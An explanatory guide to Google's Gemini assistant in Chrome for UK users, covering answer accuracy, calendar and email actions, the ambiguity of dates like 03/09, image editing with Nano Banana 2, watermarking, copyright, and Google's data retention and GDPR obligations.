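- **Prices and totals.** The user should check what each price covers, such as one night or the whole stay, and look for extra charges. This matters most when the options are close, as with the £6 between Hotels A and B.
- **Anything the page might not contain.** If Gemini gives a breakfast price for Hotel C, it did not get it from the page the user shared. The same caution applies to a summary of reviews, since the page may have loaded only some of them.
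- **Dates, deadlines and official rules.** The user should check when someone last updated the page and which part of the UK it covers.
- **Quotations.** Anyone who plans to repeat a quote should search for the exact words on the page.
- **Conditions in contracts, laws and medical advice.** The difference between buying a vape and selling one is a single word, and Gemini got it wrong.

An unfamiliar website also carries the risk of prompt injection.

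Answers about simple facts are less risky, but they can still have problems. In the EBU study, the question with the fewest problems was how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The journalists still found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of the four assistants' answers to it. The share was 46% for "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", which called for detailed figures.

A mistake often does little harm. Someone who asks for the gist of a long article to decide whether to read it will soon find out if the summary was wrong. A wrong price for a non-refundable room matters more, so it is worth checking the final total on the hotel's own booking page before paying.

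## How does it schedule meetings and draft emails?

Gemini schedules a meeting by sending a title, date and time to Google Calendar, which saves them as an event. It also drafts emails that the user can edit and send. The user has to connect Gemini to their calendar and email services first. According to Google's instructions from March 2026, Gemini can't invite anyone to a meeting, although Google said in its launch announcement that people could "schedule meetings".

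### Tool use

A language model produces text, so it can't open a calendar or save anything in it by itself. Developers solve this with tool use, which means giving the model a list of actions that other programs can carry out and the details each action needs. When the user asks for something that needs one of these actions, the model writes a structured request instead of an ordinary reply. Another program carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to write its answer.

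For a calendar event, the structured request might look like this invented example:

`create_event(title: "Planning meeting", start: 2027-09-03 14:00, end: 2027-09-03 15:00)`

The receiving program can reject a request that has no start time or is dated 31 September. It can't check a valid date, such as 3 September, against the web page because it receives only the request.

Gemini can also use several tools in a row. In an example from Tabriz, Gemini helps a user travelling to a conference by finding an old email with the event details, recommending flights using Google Flights and drafting a message telling colleagues when the user will arrive. An early mistake can affect every later step. If Gemini takes the wrong date from the email, it will recommend flights for the wrong day and give colleagues the wrong arrival time.

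### Connecting Calendar and Gmail

Users can link Gemini to other services, which Google calls connected apps. *Customize your Gemini in Chrome experience* lists four that work in the browser: Google Workspace, Google Photos, YouTube and a group called Search services. The Workspace connection covers Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Drive, Tasks and Keep, a note-taking service, so someone who only wants help with their calendar apparently has to connect their email and files too.

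The switch is in the side panel's "More" menu, under "Settings & help", "Personal Intelligence" and then "Connected Apps". If the user hasn't connected Workspace and asks for something that needs it, Gemini offers to set up the connection.

Google requires two other settings to be on: Keep Activity, which saves a record of the user's Gemini activity, and a Gmail setting called "Smart features in other Google products". With a work or school account, the administrator must also allow connected apps.

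### From a typed request to a saved event

Suppose a user has a page about a meeting open and types "Add this to my calendar".

1. Chrome gives Gemini the content of the shared tab.
2. Gemini picks out the title, date, time and place, and the names of any people.
3. It fills in anything the page leaves out, such as the year or the time the meeting ends.
4. It writes a structured request for Calendar. The event will go into the user's default calendar unless they name another.
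5. If Google's safeguards require it, Gemini asks the user to confirm.
6. Calendar saves the event. A notification offers an "Undo" option, and a link to the event appears below Gemini's reply.

It is unclear how often step 5 happens. In the UK announcement, Dsilva promised that Gemini would ask for confirmation before "sensitive actions", but didn't define them. Auto browse, which UK users don't have, should stop to confirm before it schedules an event. For Calendar, Google's *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* describes only the notification in step 6, which appears after Calendar has saved the event, so UK users may not get a chance to check the details first.

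According to the same instructions, which cover the Gemini assistant generally, Gemini can't add guests to an event, so the user has to open Calendar and invite them. It can find an event by a person's name, and Google suggests requests such as "Cancel my next meeting with" followed by the name. A surname helps if the user works with two people who share a first name.

Gemini can set a location and description when it creates an event, but it can't change either afterwards. If it saves the wrong room, the user has to correct it in Calendar.

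Mistakes can also affect other people. In January, 9to5Google (2026) reported that Gemini could now change or delete events on any calendar the user has permission to edit, including shared ones. A badly worded request could move an appointment on a family calendar. "Undo" reverses many mistakes, but it can't recall an email about a change that guests have already received. Gemini also can't undo an event the user created while Live, the spoken mode, was running in the background.

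### A meeting on 03/09

In this made-up example, a British user is planning ahead in December 2026. A supplier with offices in London and Chicago has a web page that reads "Planning meeting, 03/09, 2pm".

The date 3/9/2027 means Friday 3 September in the British day-first format but Tuesday 9 March, 178 days earlier, in the American format.

If a supplier's page gives an ambiguous date, such as 04/09, Gemini has to choose between 4 September and 9 April, because the request to Calendar needs a single date and Calendar will accept either. If the page also lists an event on 25/09, the supplier is putting the day first, because 25 can't be a month. A London address also suggests that order, but it is weaker evidence. Google's Calendar instructions don't explain how Gemini treats ambiguous dates, so users can't assume it will read the day first just because they are in the UK.

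Saving a meeting under too late a date is worse than saving it under too early a date. If Gemini saves a March meeting for September, the user gets no reminder and misses it, while a user whose September meeting is saved for March may prepare too early but still has time to notice the mistake.

This problem affects any date whose day number is 12 or lower and differs from the month number. There are 132 such dates a year, more than a third of the total.

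Before confirming an event, or straight after Calendar saves it, the user should check:

- **The month, written as a word.** "3 September" has only one meaning.
- **The day of the week.** If the page says the meeting is on a Friday, 9 March 2027 can't be right.
- **The year.** The page in this example doesn't give one.
- **The time zone.** If the supplier means 2pm in Chicago, the meeting starts at 8pm in London on either date.

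Making two requests is safer because Gemini may save the event without asking. The user can first ask, "What date is this meeting? Write the month as a word and tell me how you know." If the date isn't clear from the page, the user will have to check with the organiser. The user can then ask Gemini to add the meeting "on Friday 3 September 2027 at 2pm", so that it doesn't have to interpret the date.

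Someone who does this often can save the first question as a skill, then type "/" in the side panel and pick it from the list.

### Drafting and finding emails

Gemini can draft an email using information from an open page. For example, a user on a hotel's website could ask for a message giving a friend the address and check-in time. When Google added the feature in the US in January, a Gmail compose window opened inside the assistant and the user could send the message from there, according to Li's *Gemini in Chrome gets side panel UI, inline Gmail compose, & more*. Android Authority also reported that users could review the draft.

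Dsilva promised UK users only that Gemini could draft emails, and it is unclear whether their version has the same send button. If it doesn't, they can send the draft from Gmail.

Drafting an email is less risky than changing a calendar, because a bad draft does no harm until someone sends it. The user should still check the recipient and any dates or prices that Gemini took from the page.

Gemini can also search the user's inbox and summarise what it finds. Google warns that Gemini may rely on an older email when there is a more recent one. If a colleague suggested meeting at 2pm and later changed it to 4pm, Gemini might report 2pm. Google advises opening the sources listed under the answer, and the user should also check for later messages in the conversation.

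Gemini can't read images in emails, so it may miss the details of an invitation sent as a picture. It also can't count messages, so it can't answer questions such as "How many emails has my landlord sent me?" The user has to mention email, Gmail or another Workspace service in each new chat before Gemini will look there, but doesn't have to repeat it in follow-up questions.

### Maps and YouTube

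Maps lookups and questions about YouTube videos use public information, so the user doesn't have to connect an app, but Keep Activity must still be on.

With Maps, a user reading a restaurant review could ask where the restaurant is or what is near it. Answers about distance also depend on the user's location. Gemini can use the user's exact position if the "Precise location" permission is on. Otherwise, it has only an estimate based on the internet connection, which may point to the wrong part of a city or another town. For directions, it is safer to type a starting address or postcode.

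Gemini can find relevant YouTube videos and answer questions about them. Someone watching a 40-minute repair video could ask which tools they need, or where the presenter removes the back panel. They can quickly check the answer by playing that part of the video.

### Which requests change something

The table separates requests that only look up information from those that alter the user's account.

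| Request | Effect | Connected app needed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up a place in Maps | Reads public information | None |
| Ask about a YouTube video | Reads public information | None |
| Find an event in Calendar | Reads personal data | Google Workspace |
| Find or summarise emails | Reads personal data | Google Workspace |
| Draft an email | Writes a message but doesn't send it | Google Workspace |
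| Create, move or cancel an event | Changes the calendar | Google Workspace |
| Add an item to Google Tasks | Changes the task list | Google Workspace |

A Workspace page in a shared tab is an exception, since Gemini may read it through the user's account without this connection.

### How often it gets these tasks right

No published test appears to have measured how often Gemini in Chrome saves the right event or drafts an accurate email. Google warns that Gemini can "hallucinate", or make things up, but gives no success rate for these tasks. Tabriz wrote that Google's testers had used the assistant to find time for events in "even the most chaotic of calendars", but did not say how often it worked.

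User complaints would probably understate the number of errors. Users notice at once when Gemini fails to create an event. But if it saves a planning meeting for the wrong month, it reports success and a normal-looking event appears in the calendar, so the user may not find out until they have missed the meeting.

### Memory of past chats

In the UK, Gemini has a memory feature that lets it use details from earlier conversations in later ones. Google added the feature to the Gemini assistant there on 29 April 2026, eleven weeks before the Chrome launch, and Dsilva's announcement included it among the browser assistant's features.

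Gemini's memory stores details such as a person's name, job, hobbies or location, according to The Decoder's *Google rolls out Gemini memory in Europe*, and the model uses them when they seem relevant. In an example from Google's *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*, a user who has discussed a favourite comic book with Gemini later asks for birthday party ideas, and Gemini suggests a theme based on the book's characters.

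The setting is on by default. Users can turn it off in the Gemini app's settings, under "Personal context" and then "Memory". They can also import memories or a full chat history from another company's chatbot.

Memory can save people from repeating themselves, but the remembered details may go out of date. If someone tells Gemini in May that they live in Leeds, then moves to Bristol in August, they might still get suggestions for Leeds. They can correct this by telling Gemini about the move.

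### Personal Intelligence

Personal Intelligence goes further than memory by drawing on the user's data in services such as Gmail, Photos, Search and YouTube. UK users don't have it, even with a paid Google AI plan.

Personal Intelligence also differs from an ordinary connected app. A UK user who has connected Workspace can ask Gemini to find a hotel confirmation in Gmail. With Personal Intelligence, someone could ask for a hotel recommendation, and Gemini might base it on places they had booked before.

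Gemini can draw the wrong conclusion from such data. Google's *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* gives the example of a parent with hundreds of photos from a golf course. Gemini might infer that the parent loves golf, when the parent was there because their son plays.

Google introduced Personal Intelligence in January 2026 for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the US. It then began extending the feature to free users there (Engadget, *Google makes Gemini personalization available to free users*). In other countries, Google started with AI Plus, Pro and Ultra subscribers and planned to add free users later (PhoneArena, *Google is expanding one of the best Gemini features across the world*).

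By late November, Google's *Personal Intelligence* page described the feature as a test version for adults with personal accounts everywhere except the UK, the European Economic Area, Switzerland and Nigeria. Fewer countries have it in Chrome. Google's November help page for the browser lists only Canada, India, New Zealand and the US, although in June Google had also promised it to paying desktop users in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. Either the help page or the June promise may be out of date, but neither includes the UK.

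UK users got memory, which Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* treats as a separate setting from Personal Intelligence. The wording of the UK launch makes the two easy to confuse. In January, Tabriz said Personal Intelligence would let Chrome "remember context from past conversations", and Dsilva used almost the same phrase for the UK launch in July.

The UK also lacked Gemini Spark in September. Google has since renamed Spark's task feature Gemini Tasks, which can manage calendars and make travel bookings. Simons (2026) reported on 3 December, in *Gemini Tasks is now going global, but Europe has to wait*, that Google was adding 184 markets, none of them in Europe. Simons attributed Europe's exclusion to privacy rules, but Google doesn't appear to have confirmed this. Josh Woodward, a Google vice president, said the company hoped to bring Tasks to Europe next, but he gave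 no date and didn't mention the UK.

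## How does it edit images on a web page?

The user right-clicks a picture on a web page and types a description of the change they want. Gemini generates a new picture in the side panel. The web page stays the same, so other visitors still see the original.

### Editing a picture, step by step

Google gives these steps for a computer:

1. The user finds a picture on a web page and right-clicks it.
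2. They choose "Create image with Gemini". If the option is missing, the picture may be protected or of an unsupported type.
3. In the side panel, they describe the picture they want or pick one of Gemini's suggestions.
4. Gemini generates the new picture.
5. To keep it, they right-click it and choose "Save image as" or "Copy image".

Chrome Story (2026), a small blog about the browser, confirms that the original image is not changed and that people can edit without a paid plan. Gemini can also turn the contents of a web page into an infographic.

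Google restricts image editing more tightly than the rest of the assistant. Only adults can use it, although Google lets people generate new images from age 13, or from an older age in some countries. It isn't available on work or school accounts, even if the administrator has enabled Gemini in Chrome.

### Why other details can change

An image model takes the original picture and the typed instruction and generates a whole new picture that should match both, whereas painting in an ordinary photo editor changes only the painted area. If the instruction is "make the walls blue", the model also has to produce the window, the rug and the bookshelf again. They usually look very similar, but the rug may have a slightly different pattern or the shelf one book fewer.

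Keverenge (2026) noted in *Google launches Nano Banana 3 with precise image editing, transparent backgrounds* that this is a well-known annoyance of AI editing. Adding "keep everything else the same" to the request may help but doesn't guarantee that nothing else will change. The user should compare the new picture with the original, which is still open beside it.

### A sofa in a living room

Google's Chrome product page gives the example of a user asking Gemini to add "light contemporary furniture" to a picture of a living room.

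Someone who wants to see a particular green sofa from a shop in their living room can open a photo of the room in Chrome, right-click it and ask for "a three-seat green velvet sofa against the back wall". The model has only this description of the sofa, so the one it adds may have different arms, legs and shade of green from the one in the shop.

To copy the real sofa, the model needs a picture of it as well as the photo of the room. On the Gemini website, users can upload several pictures and ask for one that combines them, according to Google's *Generate & edit images with Gemini Apps*. Google's Chrome instructions describe starting from a single picture. Sood (2026) reported in *Google Chrome just gave its Gemini side panel a feature* that the side panel began to accept file uploads in September, but described uploading documents and didn't mention photos. The website is therefore the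 safer choice for this task.

Even a perfect copy of the sofa would not show whether it fits. If the shop lists the sofa as 228 cm wide and the back wall has 215 cm free between the door and the radiator, the sofa is 13 cm too wide. But the model could make it fit in the picture by drawing it just 6% narrower, and few people would notice.

The model can't read the right size directly from the photo either. How wide an object looks depends on its distance from the camera as well as its real width. A 228 cm sofa 4 metres away takes up as much of the photo's width as a 171 cm sofa 3 metres away. The model could estimate the scale from a familiar object, such as the door, but there is no guarantee that it will do so or that its estimate will be right. Including the measurements in the request therefore doesn't guarantee that the edited image will be to scale.

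The picture can still help the user decide whether they like a green sofa in that room, although the real fabric may be a different shade. They need a tape measure to check the size, and they should also measure the front door and any stairs.

### What Google has published about Nano Banana 2

Google released Nano Banana 2, formally called Gemini 3.1 Flash Image, on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026). Google built it on Gemini 3 Flash, one of its faster general models. It followed the original Nano Banana of August 2025 and Nano Banana Pro, a slower and more powerful model released that November. Raisinghani described the new model as offering much of Pro's quality at higher speed. Americans could edit images in Chrome a month before Nano Banana 2 was released, so they started with an older model, while UK users had Nano Banana 2 from the first day.

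Google tested the model by showing people pictures from different models side by side and asking which they preferred. It turned their choices into Elo scores, which are higher for models whose pictures people chose more often. The table shows some of the editing results from Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026). GPT Image 1.5 is OpenAI's model.

| Type of edit | Nano Banana 2 | Original Nano Banana | Nano Banana Pro | GPT Image 1.5 |
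|---|---|---|---|---|
| General editing | 1047 | 913 | 1051 | 995 |
| Changing objects or surroundings | 1018 | 945 | 1042 | 976 |
| Combining up to three pictures | 1016 | 919 | 1056 | 1014 |

On the usual Elo scale, the 134-point lead over the original Nano Banana in general editing means people would prefer the newer model's picture about 68% of the time. They would prefer it to GPT Image 1.5's about 57% of the time, though the two models scored almost the same at combining pictures. Nano Banana Pro did slightly better than Nano Banana 2 at changing objects and combining pictures, the two skills the sofa task needs. Nano Banana 2 scored 11 to 21 points higher on these three tests when it could reason first and search the web, but Google hasn't said whether it does so in Chrome.

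Nano Banana 2 did less well on an outside leaderboard for image editing, run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It scored 1,233, behind Nano Banana Pro on 1,250 and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 on 1,268, according to *Nano Banana 2 Ups Performance/Price*. OpenAI's model was on its high reasoning setting in this ranking, which may partly explain why it beat Nano Banana 2 here but lost in Google's own test.

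Both rankings measure which picture people like better. A judge who has never seen the room could easily prefer an attractive picture where the sofa is the wrong size.

Google DeepMind also lists the model's weaknesses, and several of them matter for web pictures:

- Small text often comes out blurry at the lower, 1K resolution, and long passages of text are a problem too. Google gave free users of the Gemini app 1K downloads and paying subscribers 2K, so a free user who edits a poster or a menu should check every word.
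- People don't always look the same in the new picture as in the original.
- The model sometimes confuses left and right, so it could put the sofa on the wrong side of the window.
- Its 3D reasoning is limited, which is another reason not to trust the size of the sofa.
- It occasionally pastes part of the user's picture into the new one.

In May 2026, Google allowed up to 20 Nano Banana 2 images a day in the Gemini app without a subscription, 50 with AI Plus, 100 with AI Pro and 1,000 with AI Ultra. It had warned in April that these limits could change often because of high demand. Google doesn't give a separate limit for Chrome or say whether images made there count towards the app's total.

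### Whether a newer model has replaced it

Google has released two newer versions since the UK launch, but it has not confirmed that either is in Chrome.

Schwartz (2026) reports in *Nano Banana 2.1 Now In Google AI Mode In Search* that Nano Banana 2.1 came out on 6 October 2026 and was in AI Mode the same day. In the Gemini app, Google reserved it for subscribers. When Google added it to Pics, its image-editing product, Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* that Nano Banana 2.1 is less likely to make unrequested changes.

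Nano Banana 3 followed on 8 December. It can identify an object's edges, and Google promises that users can change that object without altering the rest of the picture. It can also split a flat picture into layers. Keverenge's list of products that got the model on the first day includes the Gemini app and Google Search, and ends with "other Google products". Those could include Chrome, but Keverenge doesn't name it.

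The July announcement names Nano Banana 2. It is still the best evidence of which image model the UK version uses, because Google's Chrome product page says only "our latest state-of-the-art image model".

### How Google marks the pictures

Google marks AI-generated pictures in three ways:

- **A visible watermark** shows anyone looking at the picture that AI was involved. People can crop it out.
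- **SynthID** is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. Software can detect it, but people can't see it.
- **Content Credentials** are a record attached to the file, in a format called C2PA that many companies share. They can show which camera took a photo and which AI tools someone later used on it. A screenshot doesn't carry this record over, and some websites remove it when people upload a picture.

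A person can check a picture for SynthID by uploading it to the Gemini app and asking whether Google AI made it, according to Google's *Nano Banana 2.1*. In May 2026, Google added checks to its search tools, including AI Mode and the visual search tool Lens, where people can ask "Is this made with AI?". Search Engine Journal reported that Google planned to bring the checks to Chrome within weeks, but no confirmation has surfaced that they arrived.

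A positive watermark check is good evidence that someone used AI on the picture, but it doesn't show how much they changed or whether the picture is misleading. Google suggests, for example, asking Gemini to turn a photo of a handmade mug into a professional product shot. The result would carry a watermark even if the mug looked exactly like the real one.

A negative result proves much less than a positive one, because many image generators don't use SynthID, though several other companies are adopting it, and heavy editing can damage the invisible watermark. If a buyer sends a seller a photo of a cracked mug and the check finds no watermark, the crack could still be fake.

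### Pictures of people

Google lets users edit pictures of people, including children. Its examples include removing strangers from the background of a photo and a scratch from a grandchild's face.

Google tells users not to violate other people's privacy, and its policies aim to stop its models from producing sexually explicit images, harassment and child sexual abuse material. Gemini may remove a picture if Google's systems detect a possible violation. These systems can miss harmful requests or block harmless ones, and Google gives no error rate for them in Chrome.

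The law applies even if the filters miss something. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 makes it an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if the image is never shared. Indecent images of children are illegal throughout the UK, including realistic computer-generated ones.

A non-sexual edit can also cause harm, for example by placing a colleague at an event they never attended. Sharing that picture as real could lead to a defamation claim if it seriously damaged the colleague's reputation.

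### Copyright in the UK

A user who edits a picture in Chrome still normally needs the copyright owner's permission to copy all or a substantial part of it, unless an exception applies. The main law is the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The photographer usually owns the copyright in a photo, or their employer does if they took it for work. Permission is still needed after changing the colours or adding a sofa if a substantial part of the original is still recognisable. Borrowing only the general idea, such as a green sofa against a white wall, doesn't infringe copyright.

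In the sofa example, the user owns the copyright in a photo they took of their room, but the shop or its photographer owns the copyright in the shop's picture of the sofa. Similarly, people don't own the copyright in a wedding photo just because they appear in it.

The UK has no general copyright exception for private copying. The government introduced a narrow one in 2014, for copies of things people had bought or otherwise lawfully acquired, but the High Court quashed it the following year. Saving an edited version of a shop's photo could therefore infringe copyright even if nobody else sees it. A shop is unlikely to find out or to sue over a picture that someone used to choose a sofa. Publishing the edited photo is riskier, especially in an advert.

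The Act's "fair dealing" exceptions could cover a picture edited for purposes such as parody, criticism or non-commercial research. Whether a use is fair depends on circumstances such as how much of the work the person took and whether their version competes with the original. A joke version of a famous advert is more likely to qualify than a shop's photo with a rival's logo removed. The exception for reporting current events doesn't cover photographs.

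Users who plan to publish an edited image can avoid most of these problems by starting with their own photo or one whose licence allows changes. Some licences also require users to credit the photographer or ban commercial use. Google's terms leave the responsibility with the user. Google also receives a copy of the picture to edit it, which matters if the photo is private.

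## What data does Google receive, and what can users and employers turn off?

When someone asks Gemini in Chrome a question, Google receives the question, the content and address of every shared tab, and the user's approximate location. If the user has a personal account, Google keeps the chat for 18 months by default and can use it to train its models. Human reviewers may also read it. Turning off the Keep Activity setting stops most of this, but the user also loses the Calendar and Gmail features. Google promises most employers that it won't review their staff's chats or train its models on them without permission.

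### What each question sends

Google receives no page content through Gemini until the user has opted in and opened the assistant. After that, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated on 13 October 2026, it can collect:

- **The question**, along with any files, pictures or speech the user adds.
- **The content and address of shared tabs.** Each new chat shares the current tab by default. Other tabs need a separate choice.
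- **Location.** Google always collects a general area, which it works out from the internet connection or from a home or work address in the user's Google account. It needs permission to use the device's precise position.
- **Browsing history**, if the user asks Gemini to find a page they visited earlier. Google then receives the relevant addresses.
- **Data from connected apps**, such as emails, files and calendar events, if the user has connected them.
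- **Technical details**, such as the type of browser, device identifiers and crash reports.

A page's address can reveal what someone is reading about, even without the page's content. On the NHS website, for example, the address usually includes the name of the medical condition.

Google also warns that some of the page content Gemini uses "might not be visible to you", which could include the off-screen part of a long Google Doc. Google doesn't say whether page content includes text the user has typed into a form but not submitted. It is safer to assume that it does, and to stop sharing a tab before using it to fill in a tax return or job application.

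Google replaces a user's precise location with an area of more than 3 square kilometres that contains at least 1,000 users before storing it in their Gemini activity. A 3-square-kilometre circle has a radius of about one kilometre, so the record could still show which part of a city someone was in.

### How long Google keeps a personal user's chats

Keep Activity has the biggest effect on what happens to a chat afterwards. The table shows Google's rules for personal accounts.

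| Situation | How long Google keeps the chat | Can Google train its models on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Activity is on | 18 months, unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no limit | Yes |
| Keep Activity is off | 72 hours | No, unless the user sends feedback |
| A human reviewer has seen the chat | Up to three years | Yes, if the review was to improve Google's services |
| The user sends feedback about an answer | Up to three years | Yes |

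If a user chats with Gemini on 1 December 2026 with Keep Activity turned on, Google would automatically delete the chat around the start of June 2028. If the user instead deletes it the next day, it disappears from their account, but a copy that a reviewer has seen could remain until late 2029.

When a user sends feedback, Google also collects up to 24 hours of their recent chats, including uploaded files and data from connected apps, even if Keep Activity is off. Someone who reports a wrong restaurant address in the evening could therefore also send Google a question they asked that morning about a bank statement.

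Google treats the content of web pages differently from the chat. It logs page content to the user's account "temporarily", without saying for how many days, and leaves it out of the activity record that users can look through. But "info from websites" does go into that record when Keep Activity is on. Google doesn't explain how this differs from page content, so it is unclear whether Google can train its models on the full text of a shared page. Gemini's answers stay in the chat, so a summary of a hospital letter may remain for 18 months even after Google has deleted its copy of the letter.

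### Human reviewers and training

Human reviewers, some of whom work for outside companies, read some of the chats. They judge whether Gemini's answers were poor, inaccurate or harmful and suggest better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google doesn't publish what share of chats the reviewers read.

Google disconnects chats from the user's account before sending them to outside reviewers, but the text of a chat may still identify the person. For example, a chat about a tenancy dispute might include the tenant's name and address. Google tells users not to enter confidential information that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

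Turning off Keep Activity stops reviewers from reading future chats to improve Google's services. Reviewers may still read some chats to protect Google, its users and the public, for example when investigating abuse. Gemini's settings also don't stop Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

Google uses transcripts of Live conversations for training if Keep Activity is on, but uses the recordings only if the user agrees. It says it doesn't currently use Gemini chats to show adverts, and promises to tell users clearly if this changes.

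Turning off Keep Activity also stops Gemini from accessing Google Workspace. If the user turns the setting back on, Gemini regains access to every app they had previously connected, so ending that access permanently requires disconnecting the apps as well. Disconnecting an app doesn't delete what Gemini has already saved from it. To remove that data, the user also has to delete the chats.

### How work accounts differ

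Google makes different promises to organisations that pay for most versions of Workspace. In its privacy hub for these customers, Google says it won't have people review their content, or use it to train AI models outside the organisation, without permission. These promises cover the content and addresses of tabs that staff share with Gemini in Chrome.

| | Personal account | Work account with a qualifying Workspace plan |
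|---|---|---|
| Training Google's models | Yes, if Keep Activity is on | Only with permission |
| Human review | Some chats | Only with permission |
| Who chooses how long to keep chats | The user | The employer |
| Available periods | 3, 18 or 36 months, or no limit | 3, 18 or 36 months |
| If history is off | 72 hours | Up to 72 hours |
| Feedback | Up to three years | Up to 18 months |

Google receives the content of shared tabs with either type of account, but the employer gets stronger limits on what Google can do with it.

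Some business accounts don't get these limits. Google's *Turn the Gemini App on or off* lists several products whose users fall under the consumer terms, including Essentials Starter, Cloud Identity and Workspace Individual, a plan for people who work for themselves. A self-employed bookkeeper who pays for Workspace Individual therefore has the same exposure to human review as someone with a free account. Administrators can also let staff without a qualifying licence use Gemini, and the consumer terms apply to those staff too.

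An employee could also ask Gemini about a work document in Chrome while signed in with a personal account. The stronger promises come from the employer's agreement with Google, so they wouldn't cover that chat.

Gemini in Chrome also lacks some of the outside certifications that Google holds for Gemini elsewhere in Workspace. In October 2026 the gaps included ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, and SOC 2, a type of audit report on how a company protects data. This doesn't prove that the browser assistant is insecure, but an employer that requires ISO 27001 from its suppliers can't rely on Google's existing Gemini certificate to cover it.

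### What users can turn off

Most of the controls are in Chrome's settings, under "AI innovations" and then "Gemini in Chrome".

| Control | What it does | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a tab from the shared list | Stops sharing that tab | Answers already written from the page |
| Turn off "Share current tab by default" | New chats start without the current page | The user can still add tabs |
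| Turn off "Precise location" | Gemini in Chrome can't use the device's exact position | An estimate based on the internet connection |
| Turn off "Microphone" | Gemini in Chrome can't listen | Typed questions |
| Delete chats in Gemini Apps activity | Removes them from the account | Copies that reviewers have seen, and data saved in other Google services |
| Unpin the button | Removes "Ask Gemini" from the toolbar | All permissions and past chats |

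"Share current tab by default" is probably the most useful of these settings to turn off, because people often read private pages and only sometimes want help with them. With it off, users choose each page they share, which takes an extra click or two but makes it much harder to send a bank statement by accident.

The same settings page has a permission called "Let Gemini browse for you". It controls auto browse, which UK users don't have.

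### Why unpinning the button doesn't withdraw permission

Google lists the button under "Preferences" and access to tabs, location and the microphone under "Permissions". Changing one group doesn't change the other.

Someone who unpins the button can still open Gemini with the keyboard shortcut or from the Mac menu bar or Windows system tray. If they press the shortcut by mistake and ask a question, Chrome will still share the current tab. Turning off "Show Gemini in system tray and turn on keyboard shortcut", or the equivalent setting on a Mac, disables both the shortcut and the menu bar or tray access.

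Unpinning the Gemini button is still useful for someone who never plans to use the assistant, because Gemini receives page content only when the user opens it. Someone who has used Gemini and wants to stop completely should turn off its permissions, disconnect any apps and delete past chats before unpinning the button.

### What employers can turn off

Gemini in Chrome is on by default for organisations that haven't disabled it. Google told business customers this in March 2026, in *Gemini in Chrome expands to more countries and languages* (2026), and repeated it in June. Its help page for users says that an administrator must enable access for work accounts, but access may already be on if the administrator has never changed the settings. Both announcements came before the UK launch, so British employers should check their settings.

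Two settings control access, and both must be on:

- **The Gemini app setting** covers Gemini's website, its mobile apps and the browser assistant. Turning it off removes all of them.
- **GeminiSettings** covers the browser assistant. An employer can turn this off and still let staff use the Gemini website.

To change GeminiSettings, an administrator opens Google's Admin console, goes to "Devices", "Chrome" and "Settings", and finds "Gemini integrations" under "Generative AI". They can apply the change to the whole organisation or only to some departments or groups, so a hospital trust could block the assistant for clinical staff and leave it on for the communications team. Changes usually take a few minutes but can take up to 24 hours.

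Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, a help page for administrators, describes a general policy for Chrome's AI features. The policy's "Allow feature without improving AI models" option leaves Gemini in Chrome on by default, although an employer might choose it out of caution. Only "Do not allow feature" changes the default to off.

Employers can also see how much their staff use Gemini in Chrome, because Google includes it in the usage reports it gives administrators. UK data protection law applies to this monitoring too, so employers should tell staff about it.

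### A colleague's medical report in a shared tab

Suppose a human resources manager in Leeds has an occupational health report open in Chrome. It describes an employee's depression and recommends shorter working days. The manager asks Gemini to list the recommended changes.

The UK GDPR applies because the report is about an identifiable person. Health information is also "special category data", which gets extra protection. Most other employment details, such as salary or a disciplinary record, are ordinary personal data, which an employer still needs a lawful reason to use.

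The employer is legally responsible for how the manager uses the report at work, and has to settle several points:

1. **A lawful basis and an extra condition.** The employer needs one of the general legal grounds in Article 6 and a further condition from Article 9, because this is health data. Its duty to make reasonable adjustments for a disabled employee may justify reading the report. The employer must then show that using Gemini is a necessary and proportionate way of doing so.
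2. **Data minimisation.** The employer may use only the information it needs. The manager needs the recommendations, but sharing the tab could also send the diagnosis and medical history.
3. **Transparency.** The employee should be able to learn from the employer's privacy information that it uses services like this one.
4. **Risk assessment.** If this use is likely to create a high risk for employees, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts.

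If the manager uses an account with a qualifying Workspace plan, Google handles the report under a contract and on the employer's instructions. If the manager uses a personal account, Google can use the chat for its own purposes, and a reviewer might read about the employee's depression. The employer would find this very hard to justify. It could also count as a personal data breach, which the employer would have to report to the regulator within 72 hours unless it was unlikely to put the employee at risk.

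It is safer to turn off tab sharing and paste in only the recommendations, without the employee's name. Google still receives the pasted text, but much less information about the employee. If the report is only two pages long, the manager may find it simpler to read it.

The UK GDPR exempts private users' purely personal or household activities, such as asking Gemini to explain a father's hospital letter. The exemption doesn't cover Google. UK users deal with Google LLC, the American company, but the UK GDPR also applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the UK.

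Google says it relies on "legitimate interests" when a user gives it information about someone else. That is an Article 6 ground, but health data also needs an Article 9 condition. Google may have one, but its privacy notice doesn't name it. The father can object to Google's use of his data or ask it to correct an inaccurate answer about him, but only if he finds out that his daughter shared the letter.

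In the notice, Google names consent as its legal basis for the memory feature, although it launched the feature in the UK with the setting already on. Consent under the UK GDPR requires a clear positive action, so leaving a switch on wouldn't be enough. Google might ask for consent at another point, but the notice doesn't describe how.

### What the Information Commissioner's Office has said

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law in the UK. In January 2026, it published a report on "agentic" AI, meaning systems that can use tools and carry out open-ended tasks. The report sets out early thinking and isn't formal guidance, as Inside Privacy pointed out.

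The ICO's main message for employers, in the report's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, is that organisations remain responsible for personal information even when an AI system acts in ways they didn't expect. The regulator also says they shouldn't give a system access to information just because it might be useful later. This applies to tab sharing because an employer that leaves the default on lets Gemini receive whatever page an employee has open when they start a chat.

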